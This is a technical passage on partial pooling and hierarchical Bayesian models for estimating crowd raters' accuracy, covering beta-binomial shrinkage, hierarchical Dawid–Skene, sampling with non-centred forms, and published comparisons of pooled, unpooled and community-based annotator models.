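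$$P(\mu,\kappa \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\mu,\kappa)\prod_j \frac{B\big(x_j+\mu\kappa,\; n_j-x_j+(1-\mu)\kappa\big)}{B\big(\mu\kappa,\;(1-\mu)\kappa\big)}$$

$B$ is the beta function, which normalises the beta distribution. Each factor in the product is proportional to the probability of one rater's score, averaged over the population distribution of accuracies.

### Stein's estimator and the baseball players

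In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that, when someone estimates three or more normally distributed means at once, some other rule has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true means are. Willard James and Stein published such a rule in 1961. It shrinks every average towards a common value, and shrinks them more when they are close together. Only the total error is guaranteed to be lower in expectation, so any single estimate may get worse. The original rule also assumes that every average is equally precise. Said (2017), in *Empirical Bayes for multiple sample sizes*, points out that this usually requires equal sample sizes, which real data seldom have. The beta model avoids the problem because each rater's weight depends on that rater's own $n$.

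Bradley Efron and Carl Morris made the method famous in 1975 with the batting averages of 18 baseball players, each after 45 attempts in the 1970 season. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.070, and chance alone would have given 0.066. The James–Stein rule therefore keeps only 21% of each player's distance from the overall average of 0.265. Roberto Clemente had hit 0.400, which the rule reduces to 0.294, and he hit 0.346 in the rest of the season.

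A case study in Stan's documentation fits four models to these data and tests them on the rest of the season. The table gives the log probability that each model assigned to the players' later hits, where values closer to zero are better. The typical errors are calculated from the case study's figures.

| Estimate | Typical error | Log-probability of later hits |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's own average | 0.069 | −97.2 |
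| One average for everyone | 0.040 | −74.7 |
| Partial pooling, beta population | 0.042 | −74.3 |
| Partial pooling, normal population on log-odds | 0.038 | −71.6 |

Here too, nearly all of the improvement comes from the population, since partial pooling does about as well as giving everyone the same estimate. With 18 players, the small differences among the last three rows mean little. The shape of the population model also affects the estimates, which run from 0.22 to 0.32 with a beta population but only from 0.24 to 0.29 with a normal population on log-odds.

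### From check questions to unknown true labels

Without an answer key, a hierarchical model puts its population model on top of the Dawid–Skene confusion matrices.

Bob Carpenter introduced this combination in an unpublished 2008 manuscript. A thread on Stan's user forum with the same title, *Multilevel Bayesian Models of Categorical Data Annotation* (2019), lists the manuscript's four models. One treats all raters alike, one draws each rater's accuracies from a learned population, one does the same for items, and one combines rater and item effects. Carpenter used data from five raters who looked for decay in 3,869 dental X-rays. Raters with thousands of labels each hardly need pooling, so these data could show how the model works but not how much the model helps.

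Carpenter (2011), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding*, applied the second model to about 90,000 labels from 762 crowd workers, who judged whether documents were relevant to search queries. The labels covered 19,033 pairs of query and document. Each worker has one accuracy for relevant documents and another for irrelevant ones, and each of the two accuracies has its own beta population with a learned $\mu$ and $\kappa$. Workers differed much more in their accuracy on irrelevant documents than on relevant ones, so a new worker's estimated accuracy stays close to the average for longer on relevant documents.

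Carpenter also found that the workers who gave the most labels performed at chance. Among the 16 workers whose estimates the paper plots, the two busiest gave 3,255 and 7,438 labels, together 12% of all the labels, and each gave the same answer every time. But a population model counts each of them as at most one rater in 762, so they have little influence on the average towards which the model moves everyone else's estimates.

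### The hierarchical Dawid–Skene model

Paun and colleagues extended the model to any number of classes. A beta distribution describes a single probability, but each row of a confusion matrix contains several that must add up to 1. The model therefore works with log-odds, which can take any value. For rater $j$, true label $k$ and assigned label $l$:

$$\gamma_{jkl} \sim \text{Normal}(m_{kl},\ s_{kl}) \qquad\qquad \theta_{jkl} = \frac{e^{\gamma_{jkl}}}{\sum_{l'} e^{\gamma_{jkl'}}}$$

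The second formula, the softmax function, turns a row of log-odds into probabilities. Suppose raters can call a message "harmful", "borderline" or "harmless", and a rater's values for a truly harmful message are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the middle value rises to 2, the probabilities become 47%, 47% and 6%, so this rater often mistakes harmful messages for borderline ones.

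Each cell of the matrix has its own mean $m_{kl}$ and spread $s_{kl}$. The means describe a typical rater's confusion matrix, including common mistakes. If most raters confuse "harmful" with "borderline", the model predicts the same confusion for a rater who has labelled only three messages. A model that learned only an average accuracy would not capture this pattern.

The spreads control how much raters can differ from one another, as $\kappa$ did above. When every $s_{kl}$ is zero, all raters share one matrix, which Pullin and colleagues call the homogeneous Dawid–Skene model. As the spreads grow, the model approaches the ordinary Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each matrix separately. With a hundred raters and five classes, the raters' matrices take 2,000 numbers, and the hierarchical model adds only 40 for the population, which constrain the other 2,000.

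That count of 40 accounts for a redundancy in the softmax. Adding the same amount to every value in a row leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine the row's overall level. NumPyro's *Example*, a Python implementation, sets the last value in each row to 0, leaving $K-1$ free values per row.

The true labels are still unknown, so the model estimates them along with everything else. It infers each item's label from the raters' matrices, as in Dawid and Skene's expectation step, and uses the inferred labels to compute fractional counts that replace $x$ and $n$. It then pools each row separately across raters. A rater who has labelled 200 harmless messages and three harmful ones has plenty of data for the first row but very little for the second.

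The model has a weakness because it draws each row independently. Suppose a rater labels 200 harmless messages and 3 harmful ones, and answers "harmless" every time. Assume the true labels are known and each row has a beta population with $\mu = 0.75$ and $\kappa = 20$. The rater's estimated accuracy is 215/220, or 98%, on harmless messages and 15/23, or 65%, on harmful ones, even though the rater recognised none of the harmful ones. A "harmless" label from this rater then counts as evidence of almost three to one that a message is harmless, although it carries no information. An analyst would suspect the rater, because someone who has never used a label is probably ignoring the items. The model could account for this pattern if its population included correlations between rows. The case study for Stan notes that the log-odds form makes such extensions easier to add, but the model that Paun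 and colleagues tested does not include them.

### Fixed and learned priors

A fixed prior on the ordinary Dawid–Skene model also pulls the estimates for raters with few answers towards a set value, but the labels cannot change that value. Pullin and colleagues' default corresponds to $\mu = 0.6$ and $\kappa = 8$. In the workforce above, whose members average 75%, a typical rater with five answers would get an estimate of 66%. The typical error would be 13 points, compared with 8.5 using the learned values and 9.4 from ignoring the answers and guessing the true average. A fixed prior with $\mu = 0.75$ and $\kappa = 20$ would do as well as the learned one, but the analyst would have to know those numbers beforehand.

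Priors that look neutral can also be far off. Paun and colleagues give their unpooled Dawid–Skene model a uniform prior, equivalent to adding one imaginary label to every cell. With five classes, a rater who has labelled four items of a class, all correctly, gets an estimate of 5/9, or 56%. Other fixed priors change with the number of classes for reasons unrelated to the raters. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) calculate that the prior suggested in Stan's guide is worth 3.5*K* − 1 observations, which is 6 with two classes and 16.5 with five.

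A learned prior also lets one rater's labels affect another rater's estimate. If a hundred colleagues turn out to be highly accurate, the estimated accuracy of a newcomer with three labels rises. Under a fixed prior, colleagues' labels help only by making the estimates of the true labels more certain.

The hierarchical model still needs priors for the means and spreads, though these matter less as the number of raters grows. Paun and colleagues centre all the means on zero, so their prior doesn't favour correct answers. Pullin and colleagues do the same in the first version of their paper, but centre the diagonal cells on 2 in the published version. A rater with these central values labels 88% of items correctly with two classes and 65% with five. With only a few raters, the spread stays uncertain, so its prior has more influence. For Clemente, Albert's prior gives an estimate of 0.30 and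 the one in the Stan case study gives 0.32.

### Raters with known characteristics

Partial pooling assumes exchangeability: before seeing the labels, nothing distinguishes one rater from another. A developer often knows something relevant, such as whether a rater has had training. In the log-odds form, the model can include this as a regression. For a single accuracy per rater with log-odds $\gamma_j$:

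$$\gamma_j \sim \text{Normal}(a + b\,w_j,\ s)$$

Here $w_j$ is 1 for trained raters and 0 for others, and the model learns $b$ along with its other parameters. Each rater's estimate now moves towards the average for similar raters. Suppose trained raters average 85% and untrained ones 70%, with $\kappa = 20$ in both groups. A score of 2 out of 5 then gives an estimate of 76% for a trained rater and 64% for an untrained one. A score of 80 out of 200 gives 44% and 43%, because the rater's own record outweighs either average.

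If training explains part of the difference between raters, the remaining spread $s$ is smaller and the model pools more strongly within each group. This helps when the characteristic predicts accuracy. The number of labels a rater has given might be a useful characteristic, since every dataset contains it and the busiest workers in Carpenter's crowd were the worst. But a straight-line effect could mislead, because two of those workers never read the documents, and their results are little evidence about honest people who work hard. Paun and colleagues mention rater characteristics as a possible extension but did not test any. They warn that a badly specified model of such features can do more harm than good, because it biases the other estimates.

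### Predicting a new rater

The population model also predicts the accuracy of someone who has not labelled anything yet. With $\mu = 0.75$ and $\kappa = 20$, the best guess is 75%, with a 90% chance that the true accuracy lies between 58% and 89%. A developer could use this range to decide how many raters to assign to each item before hiring them. Unpooled models cannot make this prediction because they have no population model. To include them in a test of how well each model predicted unseen labels, Paun and colleagues had to put some of every rater's labels in the training set.

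In the log-odds form, the expected accuracy of a new rater is the average accuracy of many raters simulated from the population, which differs from the accuracy at the mean log-odds. A mean of 1.1 corresponds to 75% accuracy, but if the spread is 2, the average accuracy across the population is only 66%. This is because a rater far below the mean loses more accuracy than a rater equally far above it gains.

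### Fitting the population and the raters together

A hierarchical model cannot be fitted by searching jointly for the rater and population parameters that make the data most probable. If every rater's log-odds equal the population mean, shrinking the spread towards zero makes the normal density at those values grow without limit. As Carpenter notes, the likelihood then tends to infinity, and the search ends in complete pooling regardless of the labels.

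Plug-in empirical Bayes avoids the problem in two stages. It first averages over the possible values of each rater's parameters to find the population mean and spread that best fit the labels. It then treats that mean and spread as known and estimates each rater's parameters. The average has an exact formula for the beta model, given above, but not for the hierarchical Dawid–Skene model, and Paun and colleagues point out that each such model needs its own approximation.

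Full Bayesian sampling draws thousands of complete sets of parameter values in proportion to their probability given the labels. In some draws the spread is small and pooling is strong, and in others the spread is larger and pooling is weaker. Averaging over the draws includes the uncertainty about the spread in every rater's estimate, whereas the plug-in method leaves it out by fixing the spread at a single value. In the baseball data the difference is modest. Albert obtains a 90% interval for Clemente of 0.242 to 0.395, and fixing $\kappa$ at its most probable value would give roughly 0.25 to 0.38.

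The two common ways to draw the samples are Gibbs sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Gibbs sampling resembles EM with random draws. It draws the true labels given the confusion matrices, then the matrices given the labels, then the population parameters given the matrices, and repeats. Carpenter used it in 2011, and sampling for the 762 workers took a few hours. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method in Stan and NumPyro, uses the slope of the probability surface to make long moves. True labels are discrete and have no slope, so the software sums over them, as in the Dawid–Skene likelihood, then calculates each item's label probabilities for each draw.

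Analysts run several chains of draws from different starting points and check that the results match. They can also simulate labels from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) uses these posterior predictive checks, a Bayesian counterpart of the chi-squared test, for a rating model in which items also differ. A similar check on raters could show that their accuracies form two clusters when the model assumes one.

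### Why sparse labels make sampling difficult

When most raters have few labels, a small spread in the raters' log-odds and a large one can both fit the data. The smaller the spread, the closer every rater's log-odds must lie to the mean, so the probable values form a funnel when plotted against the spread, with a narrow neck where the spread is small and a wide mouth where it is large. Betancourt and Girolami (2013) explain in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* that the neck and the mouth contain comparable amounts of probability, so a sampler has to explore both.

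Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves in steps of fixed size $\epsilon$, and its path is stable only if $\epsilon\sqrt{\lambda} < 2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the surface. For a rater with almost no labels, the curvature is about $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the population spread, so the step must be shorter than $2s$. A spread of 1 allows steps of up to 2, and a spread of 0.05 allows only 0.1. The longest stable step at the wide mouth of the funnel is therefore 20 times too long for the narrow neck. The sampler tends to miss the small spreads, so it pools the estimates too little. Rescaling all the parameters once doesn't help, because the right scale changes along the funnel.

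The usual remedy is to write the same model in its non-centred form:

$$\gamma_{jkl} = m_{kl} + s_{kl}\,z_{jkl} \qquad\qquad z_{jkl} \sim \text{Normal}(0,1)$$

The sampler now explores $z$, the number of spreads by which a rater differs from the mean. When labels are scarce, $z$ has nearly the same distribution whether the spread is large or small, so most of the funnel disappears. The model and its correct answers do not change. In the baseball case study, the original, centred form had 87 unstable paths, and its 10,000 draws gave as much information about the spread as about 236 independent draws would. The non-centred form raised this to about 3,600, though that run also used smaller steps. Paun and colleagues found that they needed the non-centred form to fit their partially pooled models reliably.

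With plentiful labels, the centred form works better. The data then fix a rater's log-odds, so $z$ has to change whenever the spread does, and the two depend on each other again. Betancourt and Girolami remark that anyone with enough data to prefer the centred form often has little need for partial pooling. Rater data can contain both cases. In Phrase Detectives, most players gave few labels, but one gave 3,395. Papaspiliopoulos, Roberts and Sköld (2007), in *A General Framework for the Parametrization of Hierarchical Models*, describe partially non-centred forms, which lie between the centred and non-centred forms and are less sensitive to the amount of data. Another option is to change the sampler. *Adaptive Riemannian Manifold Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Hierarchical Metric* (2026) shows that a suitable change to the sampler's mass matrix, which sets how far it moves in each direction,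 has the same effect as rewriting the model in non-centred form.

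## Tests of pooling, and what happens when raters form several groups

Paun and colleagues made the main comparison of pooled and unpooled models on real labels. They fitted six models to four datasets and tested how well each one recovered the items' true labels, predicted held-out labels, and estimated the raters' accuracy.

### Six models on four datasets

One of the six models uses complete pooling and gives all raters the same confusion matrix. Dawid–Skene and MACE use no pooling. The hierarchical Dawid–Skene model draws each rater's matrix from a learned population. The last two models include item difficulty: one does not model differences between raters, and the other subtracts each item's difficulty from the rater's ability.

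| Dataset | Task | Items | Raters | Classes | Median labels per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense | Choose the meaning of a word | 177 | 34 | 3 | 20 |
| Entailment | Decide whether one sentence implies another | 800 | 164 | 2 | 20 |
| Event order | Decide which of two events came first | 462 | 76 | 2 | 16 |
| Phrase Detectives | Classify phrases in a text | 5,892 | 294 | 4 | 13 |

Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced the first three datasets, with ten labels for every item, and players of an online game produced the fourth. All four come from ordinary annotation tasks with expert answers, and none of the labels were used to train an AI system on human preferences.

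The first score is the share of items on which the model's inferred label matches the experts' label.

| Model | Word sense | Entailment | Event order | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 99% | 90% | 94% | 88% |
| Complete pooling | 99% | 89% | 94% | 87% |
| Dawid–Skene | 99% | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| MACE | 99% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| Hierarchical Dawid–Skene | 99% | 93% | 94% | 89% |
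| Item difficulty only | 99% | 89% | 94% | – |
| Raters and item difficulty | 99% | 93% | 94% | – |

On the three Mechanical Turk datasets, the hierarchical model matched or slightly outperformed the unpooled models. Its one-point lead over Dawid–Skene on entailment is about eight sentence pairs and is not statistically significant. With ten labels per item, a better rater model has little left to correct. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reports that majority vote outperforms most rater models when items have many labels.

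For the second score, Paun and colleagues divided each rater's labels into five parts, hid one part at a time and measured the log probability the model gave the hidden labels. Values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Word sense | Entailment | Event order | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | −0.75 | −5.93 | −5.84 | −4.67 |
| Dawid–Skene | −1.19 | −4.98 | −2.61 | −2.99 |
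| MACE | −0.70 | −4.86 | −2.65 | −3.52 |
| Hierarchical Dawid–Skene | −0.63 | −4.71 | −2.62 | −3.02 |
| Item difficulty only | −0.75 | −5.97 | −5.84 | – |
| Raters and item difficulty | −0.59 | −4.79 | −2.63 | – |

The clearest benefit of partial pooling is in the word-sense column. Nearly all of those raters were more than 95% accurate, so they differed little. Dawid–Skene still had to estimate six numbers for each rater, although half of them gave 20 labels or fewer, and it fitted chance variation as if it were real differences between raters. The figures are totals per item, so with ten labels per item they correspond to a typical probability of 89% for a hidden label under Dawid–Skene, 93% under complete pooling and 94% under the hierarchical model. On entailment, where raters did differ, complete pooling predicted badly and the hierarchical model predicted best, as shrinkage theory predicts.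 On event order, however, the three models of individual raters' confusion matrices or credibility performed almost equally well.

For the third score, Paun and colleagues computed the share of each rater's labels that matched the model's inferred labels and the share that matched the experts' labels, then correlated the two shares across raters.

| Model | Word sense | Entailment | Event order | Phrase Detectives |
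|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Complete pooling | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MACE | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Hierarchical Dawid–Skene | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Item difficulty only | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.93 | – |
| Raters and item difficulty | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | – |

This score depends only on the inferred labels, not on the confusion matrices that the models estimate, so a model that labels items well will nearly always score well. The score therefore cannot show whether shrinkage made the estimated matrices more accurate for raters with few labels, which is the main purpose of a population model. A direct test would use expert labels to measure each rater's errors and compare them with the estimated matrix, separately for raters with few and many labels.

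### Why pooling did worse on Phrase Detectives

On Phrase Detectives, the hierarchical model recovered 89% of the labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 94%, a statistically significant difference. The correlation with the raters' true accuracy was also lower for the hierarchical model, at 0.76 compared with 0.88 for Dawid–Skene. Partial pooling ought to help most on this dataset, because its typical rater gave the fewest labels. Later summaries tend to omit this exception. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of models of rater disagreement, cites the comparison as showing that partial pooling "best balances expressivity and generalization".

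Paun and colleagues suggest that the players formed two groups: a handful of skilled players who made most of the labels, and a large number of much weaker players who made the rest. A single bell-shaped distribution describes such a population badly, and the unpooled models avoid the problem because they assume no population distribution. Paun and colleagues propose using a distribution with several peaks instead, but they did not fit one, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

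Parts of it are easy to support. The published quartiles imply that the busiest quarter of players gave at least 86% of the labels. The game also links skill to activity. *Aggregating Crowdsourced and Automatic Judgments to Scale Up a Corpus* (Yu, Paun and colleagues, 2022) explains that newcomers first label phrases with known answers and move on to unfinished texts only when they are accurate enough. Players then earn extra points when others agree with them. By October 2022, 61,391 people had registered and a little over 4,000 had passed this first stage.

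But the explanation doesn't fully account for the result, because shrinkage hardly moves the estimate for a player with a thousand labels towards the population mean. If the skilled players gave most of the labels, their estimates should have stayed almost the same.

Pooling is most likely to do harm in the rows of the confusion matrix for rare classes, where even a player who labels many phrases has few labels. The published scores are consistent with this. Precision is the share of phrases the model put in a class that belong there, and recall is the share of phrases belonging to a class that the model put there. Averaged over the four classes, the hierarchical model had a precision of 0.76, against 0.88 for Dawid–Skene, but a slightly higher recall, 0.89 against 0.87. This would happen if the model moved too many phrases from the common class into rare ones.

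An invented example shows how shrinkage could do that. In "John is a teacher", the phrase "a teacher" belongs to the class "property", because it describes John without introducing anyone. Many players would call it "new". Suppose that 65% of phrases are new and 5% are properties, and that the average player mistakes 60% of properties for new phrases. A skilled player makes this mistake only 20% of the time, but has seen just five properties and got one wrong. With $\kappa = 15$, the pooled estimate of this player's error is

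$$\frac{1 + 0.6 \times 15}{5 + 15} = 50\%$$

Suppose three such players call a phrase "new" and two average players call it a "property". Suppose also that skilled players label 95% of new phrases correctly, and average players call only 3% of them properties. If those are the only two candidates, the phrase has an 11% probability of being a property when the model uses the skilled players' real error of 20%. With the pooled estimate of 50%, the probability is 67%, and the model gives the phrase the wrong label. The weak players' errors lead the model to treat a "new" label as weak evidence against a property, even when the label comes from a skilled player.

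If this account is right, the damage was to the estimates for capable players and for classes they seldom saw. Results for two lists of known players are consistent with it. For seven players who had admitted to spamming, both models' accuracy estimates correlated perfectly with the players' true accuracy. For 19 established good players, the correlation was 0.99 under Dawid–Skene and 0.91 under the hierarchical model. The spammers almost always answered "new", the most common class, so their accuracy was easy to calculate, whereas the good players used all four classes.

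There are two other reasons to doubt the comparison. Among players with at least five labels, the hierarchical model predicted hidden labels about as well as Dawid–Skene (−3.02 against −2.99). If the model's assumed population fit the players badly, its predictions would normally be bad too, so the two models seem to have reached different estimates of the true labels that fit the players' behaviour about equally well. The models also differ in their priors, not only in pooling. Simulating players with known error rates could separate the effect of these priors from the effect of having two groups.

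### One population or two

Partial pooling can go wrong in two ways when a workforce contains different kinds of rater. If the analyst cannot tell in advance which rater is of which kind, the raters are still exchangeable, and the only fault is that the model wrongly assumes a bell-shaped population. If something visible reveals a rater's kind, such as the number of labels, the raters are no longer exchangeable, because the analyst has reason to expect some to be better than others and the model ignores that information. A model that assumes a single bell-shaped population would have both faults when applied to the crowd that Paun and colleagues describe.

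A calculation with known answers shows the effect of the wrong shape. Suppose 80% of raters are right 85% of the time on two-way questions and the other 20% guess. The mean accuracy is 78% and the standard deviation is 14 points. The beta distribution with that mean and spread has $\kappa = 7.8$, so a rater who gets 5 of 10 right has an estimated accuracy of

$$\frac{5 + 0.78 \times 7.8}{10 + 7.8} = 0.62$$

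Nobody in this workforce is 62% accurate. A model with two groups first asks which group the rater belongs to. A guesser gets exactly 5 of 10 right 24.6% of the time, and a careful rater 0.85% of the time. Weighting these by the sizes of the groups gives

$$P(\text{guesser}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.246}{0.2 \times 0.246 + 0.8 \times 0.0085} = 0.88$$

The estimate is then 0.88 × 0.50 + 0.12 × 0.85 = 0.54. The table repeats the calculation for other scores.

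| Score | Single beta population | Probability of being a guesser | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 57% | 98% | 51% |
| 5 of 10 | 62% | 88% | 54% |
| 6 of 10 | 68% | 56% | 65% |
| 7 of 10 | 73% | 18% | 79% |
| 8 of 10 | 79% | 4% | 84% |
| 10 of 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 85% |

In the middle of the table, one more correct answer raises the two-group estimate from 65% to 79%, whereas each correct answer raises the beta estimate by six points. This difference affects how much raters' votes count. With the weighted-vote rule's logarithmic weights, a rater who scored 5 of 10 would have 37% as much weight as one who scored 8 of 10 under the single beta population, and 10% as much with two groups.

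The overall gain is smaller than this suggests. Across the whole workforce, the typical error of the estimates falls from 9.3 points to 8.2. The two-group model also overrates some guessers, since 17% of them score 7 or more by luck and so look like careful raters. The model helps little when there are too few answers to place a rater in a group. For a rater who gets two of four questions right, the single-population model gives an estimate of 68.5% and the two-group model gives 67.8%.

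### Models that sort raters into groups

A group model has to learn the groups as well as the membership. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014), in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing*, give each rater $j$ a hidden community $g_j$ and draw the log-odds of the rater's confusion matrix from that community's values:

$$g_j \sim \text{Categorical}(h) \qquad\qquad \gamma_{jkl} \sim \text{Normal}(m_{g_j kl},\ s)$$

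The shares $h$ give the size of each community. With one community, the model is a hierarchical Dawid–Skene model with one spread for all the cells. The method chooses the number of communities by fitting the model with different numbers and keeping the one under which the labels are most probable.

Community membership applies to the whole confusion matrix, so evidence from a common class affects the estimate for a rare one. This corrects a weakness of the ordinary hierarchical model, which estimated 65% accuracy on harmful messages for a rater who had called every message harmless. Suppose the model has one community of such raters and another of careful raters who are right 85% of the time. A rater who labels 200 harmless messages in a row "harmless" then almost certainly belongs to the first community, and the estimated accuracy on harmful messages falls close to zero, even if the rater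 has seen only three of them. Community membership could also help a capable Phrase Detectives player, because a good record on common phrases would keep the model from underestimating the player's accuracy on rare ones.

Venanzi and colleagues tested the model on four sets of crowd labels with expert answers. Two resemble preference data for AI. Raters compared two lists of suggested search queries in one set and two pages of search results in the other. In both, they could prefer either side or neither. In the remaining two sets, raters judged the sentiment of tweets about the weather and the presence of adult content. Venanzi and colleagues compared the model with the majority vote, Dawid–Skene and a Bayesian Dawid–Skene model with a fixed prior.

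When labels were scarce, the community model was ahead on all four datasets. Its largest lead over the next-best method was 8.4 points on search results, 7.5 on query suggestions, 3.9 on adult content and 2.7 on tweets, but its lead was usually smaller. Each method also selected the next items to label, choosing those for which its estimates were least certain. The community model's lead may therefore come partly from better choices of items as well as better estimates of the raters.

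With all the labels on the expert-labelled items, the picture was mixed.

| Dataset | Expert-labelled items | Dawid–Skene | Bayesian, fixed prior | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query suggestions | 155 | 97.2% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Search results | 399 | 67.0% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Tweets | 300 | 83.0% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Adult content | 307 | 96.0% | 96.4% | 97.6% |

The last two columns differ by about eight items on the tweets and two to four on the other datasets. The community model's probabilities were less trustworthy than its labels. It did worse than the fixed-prior model on three datasets and equalled it on the fourth, using a score that penalises confident mistakes.

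That overconfidence may come partly from the spread $s$ within a community, which Venanzi and colleagues fixed at 0.1, making members almost identical. For a two-class rater who is right 85% of the time, this spread allows a standard deviation in accuracy of about two percentage points, which is as strong as a beta population with $\kappa$ near 390. A rater would need about 390 labels on items of one class before their own record counted as much as the community's. A hierarchical model would have estimated the spread from the labels.

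On search results, 47% of raters nearly always chose one side or the other, 34% nearly always declared no preference, and only about 19% were accurate or mostly accurate. A model with a single population would place its average rater somewhere among these groups, where there may be few real raters. On adult content, the model put 99% of the 148 raters in one community, leaving only one or two people outside it.

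Communities can also help with numerical reports. In *Bayesian Modelling of Community-Based Multidimensional Trust in Participatory Sensing Under Data Sparsity*, Venanzi et al. used them to combine people's estimates of where Wi-Fi hotspots were. They report that their method was up to 16.6% more accurate than existing methods, and up to 49% more effective when reports were sparse.

### Letting the number of groups grow

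Moreno, Artés-Rodríguez and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing*, avoid choosing a number of groups by using a prior called the Chinese restaurant process. It treats raters as if they arrived one at a time and either joined an existing group or started a new one:

$$P(\text{join group } g) = \frac{n_g}{J - 1 + \alpha} \qquad\qquad P(\text{start a new group}) = \frac{\alpha}{J-1+\alpha}$$

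Here $n_g$ is the number of other raters in group $g$, $J$ is the total number of raters, and the model estimates $\alpha$ from the data. If the other 99 raters form groups of 79 and 20 and $\alpha = 1$, the hundredth rater has a 79% prior probability of joining the first group, 20% of joining the second, and 1% of starting a new one. The rater's labels then update these probabilities. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, all raters fall into one group. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, each rater forms a separate group and nothing is pooled.

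The simpler of the two models in the paper gives all members of a group the same confusion matrix. *Unsupervised Crowdsourcing with Accuracy and Cost Guarantees* (2022) also uses one matrix per group, and describes this as reasonable when each group has many workers and learning individual matrices is not worthwhile. The second model lets members' matrices vary around their group's average and learns how much they vary. On real data, the two models recovered almost the same labels, but the simpler one split the raters into many more groups because it forced members of a group to be identical.

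| Dataset | Items | Majority vote | No pooling | Groups, identical members | Groups, varying members | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 108 | 75.9% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 11.3 and 3.3 |
| Entailment | 800 | 91.9% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 7.7 and 2.3 |
| Emotion in headlines | 100 | 80.0% | 85.0% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 3.5 and 2.3 |
| Event order | 462 | 93.9% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 6.2 and 3.2 |

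Only the headline dataset shows a noticeable gain, of four headlines out of a hundred. Moreno and colleagues then removed labels at random, 50 times for each level of sparsity. As headline labels became sparser, the unpooled model did worse than the majority vote, while the grouped models still did better. Grouping also helped on the entailment dataset when labels were scarce, but made no clear difference on the bird or event-order datasets. When labels are very sparse, the prior outweighs them and puts nearly all raters in one group. This is effectively complete pooling, which avoids bad guesses about individual raters but can't be used to identify the unreliable ones.

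In simulations with 200 raters in three groups, the grouped models recovered more true labels than the unpooled one. The difference was largest when 97.5% of the labels were missing, which left the average rater with 12 or 13. When Moreno and colleagues drew all the raters from a single population, so that there were no separate groups to find, the grouped models did exactly as well as the unpooled one.

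These results don't establish that several groups are better than one learned population. Both papers compare grouped models with models that have a fixed prior, so the gains combine the benefits of pooling and grouping. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from two datasets that Moreno and colleagues and Paun and colleagues both used. The ordinary hierarchical model and the grouped models each recovered 93% of the entailment labels and 94% of the event-order labels. Neither paper on groups includes Phrase Detectives, the dataset where one population seems to have failed.

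The groups are still useful as descriptions. Among the raters of bird photographs, 15% were experts and 36% recognised one species but not the other, while the rest tended to give every photograph the same answer. A developer could train the second group and replace the last. *Learning Ambiguity from Crowd Sequential Annotations* (2023) reports a milder division among people who tagged names in text, with two clusters that were both reliable on several of the tags. In a simulated crowd, the same model separated a cluster that identified more than 70% of the tags correctly on average from one that identified fewer than 30%. Moreno and colleagues caution against treating the number of groups as a fact about the workforce. Models of this type do not reliably recover a true number of groups, and it is unclear that a real crowd has one.

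### Rare exceptions and busy raters

When only a few raters are unusual, a simpler alternative to modelling several groups is to keep a single population with heavier tails, for example by replacing the normal distribution of log-odds with a Student-t distribution. The pull towards the mean grows in proportion to a rater's distance from it under a normal distribution, whereas under a Student-t it grows at first and then fades, because the heavier tails make extreme raters more probable.

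Suppose the population centres on 85% accuracy with a spread of 0.5 in log-odds, and one rater gets 20 of 100 check questions right, perhaps after misreading the instructions. That rater's most probable accuracy is 30% with a normal population, but 21% with a Student-t population that has the same centre and scale and four degrees of freedom. A typical rater's estimate hardly changes. Heavy tails suit isolated exceptions, but not a group as large as the guessers above, who make up a fifth of the workforce. None of the comparisons in this section includes a heavy-tailed population, so the argument for using one is mathematical.

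Where busy raters are better than occasional ones, the regression on rater characteristics can include the logarithm of each rater's number of labels, so that the population mean depends on how many labels a rater has given. With a separate slope $b$ for each cell of the confusion matrix, this could correct the Phrase Detectives example. If busy players mistake 20% of properties for new phrases on average, the estimated error rate for the skilled player who got one of five wrong is (1 + 0.2 × 15)/20 = 20% instead of 50%. The disputed phrase's probability of being a property then returns to 11%. Unlike a group model, the regression has no hidden group memberships to infer and adds only one parameter per cell.

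The sign of $b$ would differ between workforces. It would probably be positive for players who earn points for accuracy, but could be negative in Carpenter's relevance data, where the two busiest workers never read the documents. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, by Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, also explains how to add rater characteristics but does not test them.

### Items that are harder than others

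A population model describes only the raters, even when its shape fits them well. If some items are harder than others and the model omits this, it attributes the effects of difficulty to the raters.

First, raters look too accurate. Suppose three equally able raters label messages from two equally common classes. Half of the messages are easy and half are hard, and each rater is right on 98% of the easy ones and 62% of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If every message were equally difficult, two raters would agree on 68% of messages. Here they agree on 96% of the easy ones and 53% of the hard ones, or 74% overall. In a model without a difficulty term, the extra agreement can come only from greater accuracy, so the three-rater formula estimates each rater's accuracy at 85% instead of 80%.

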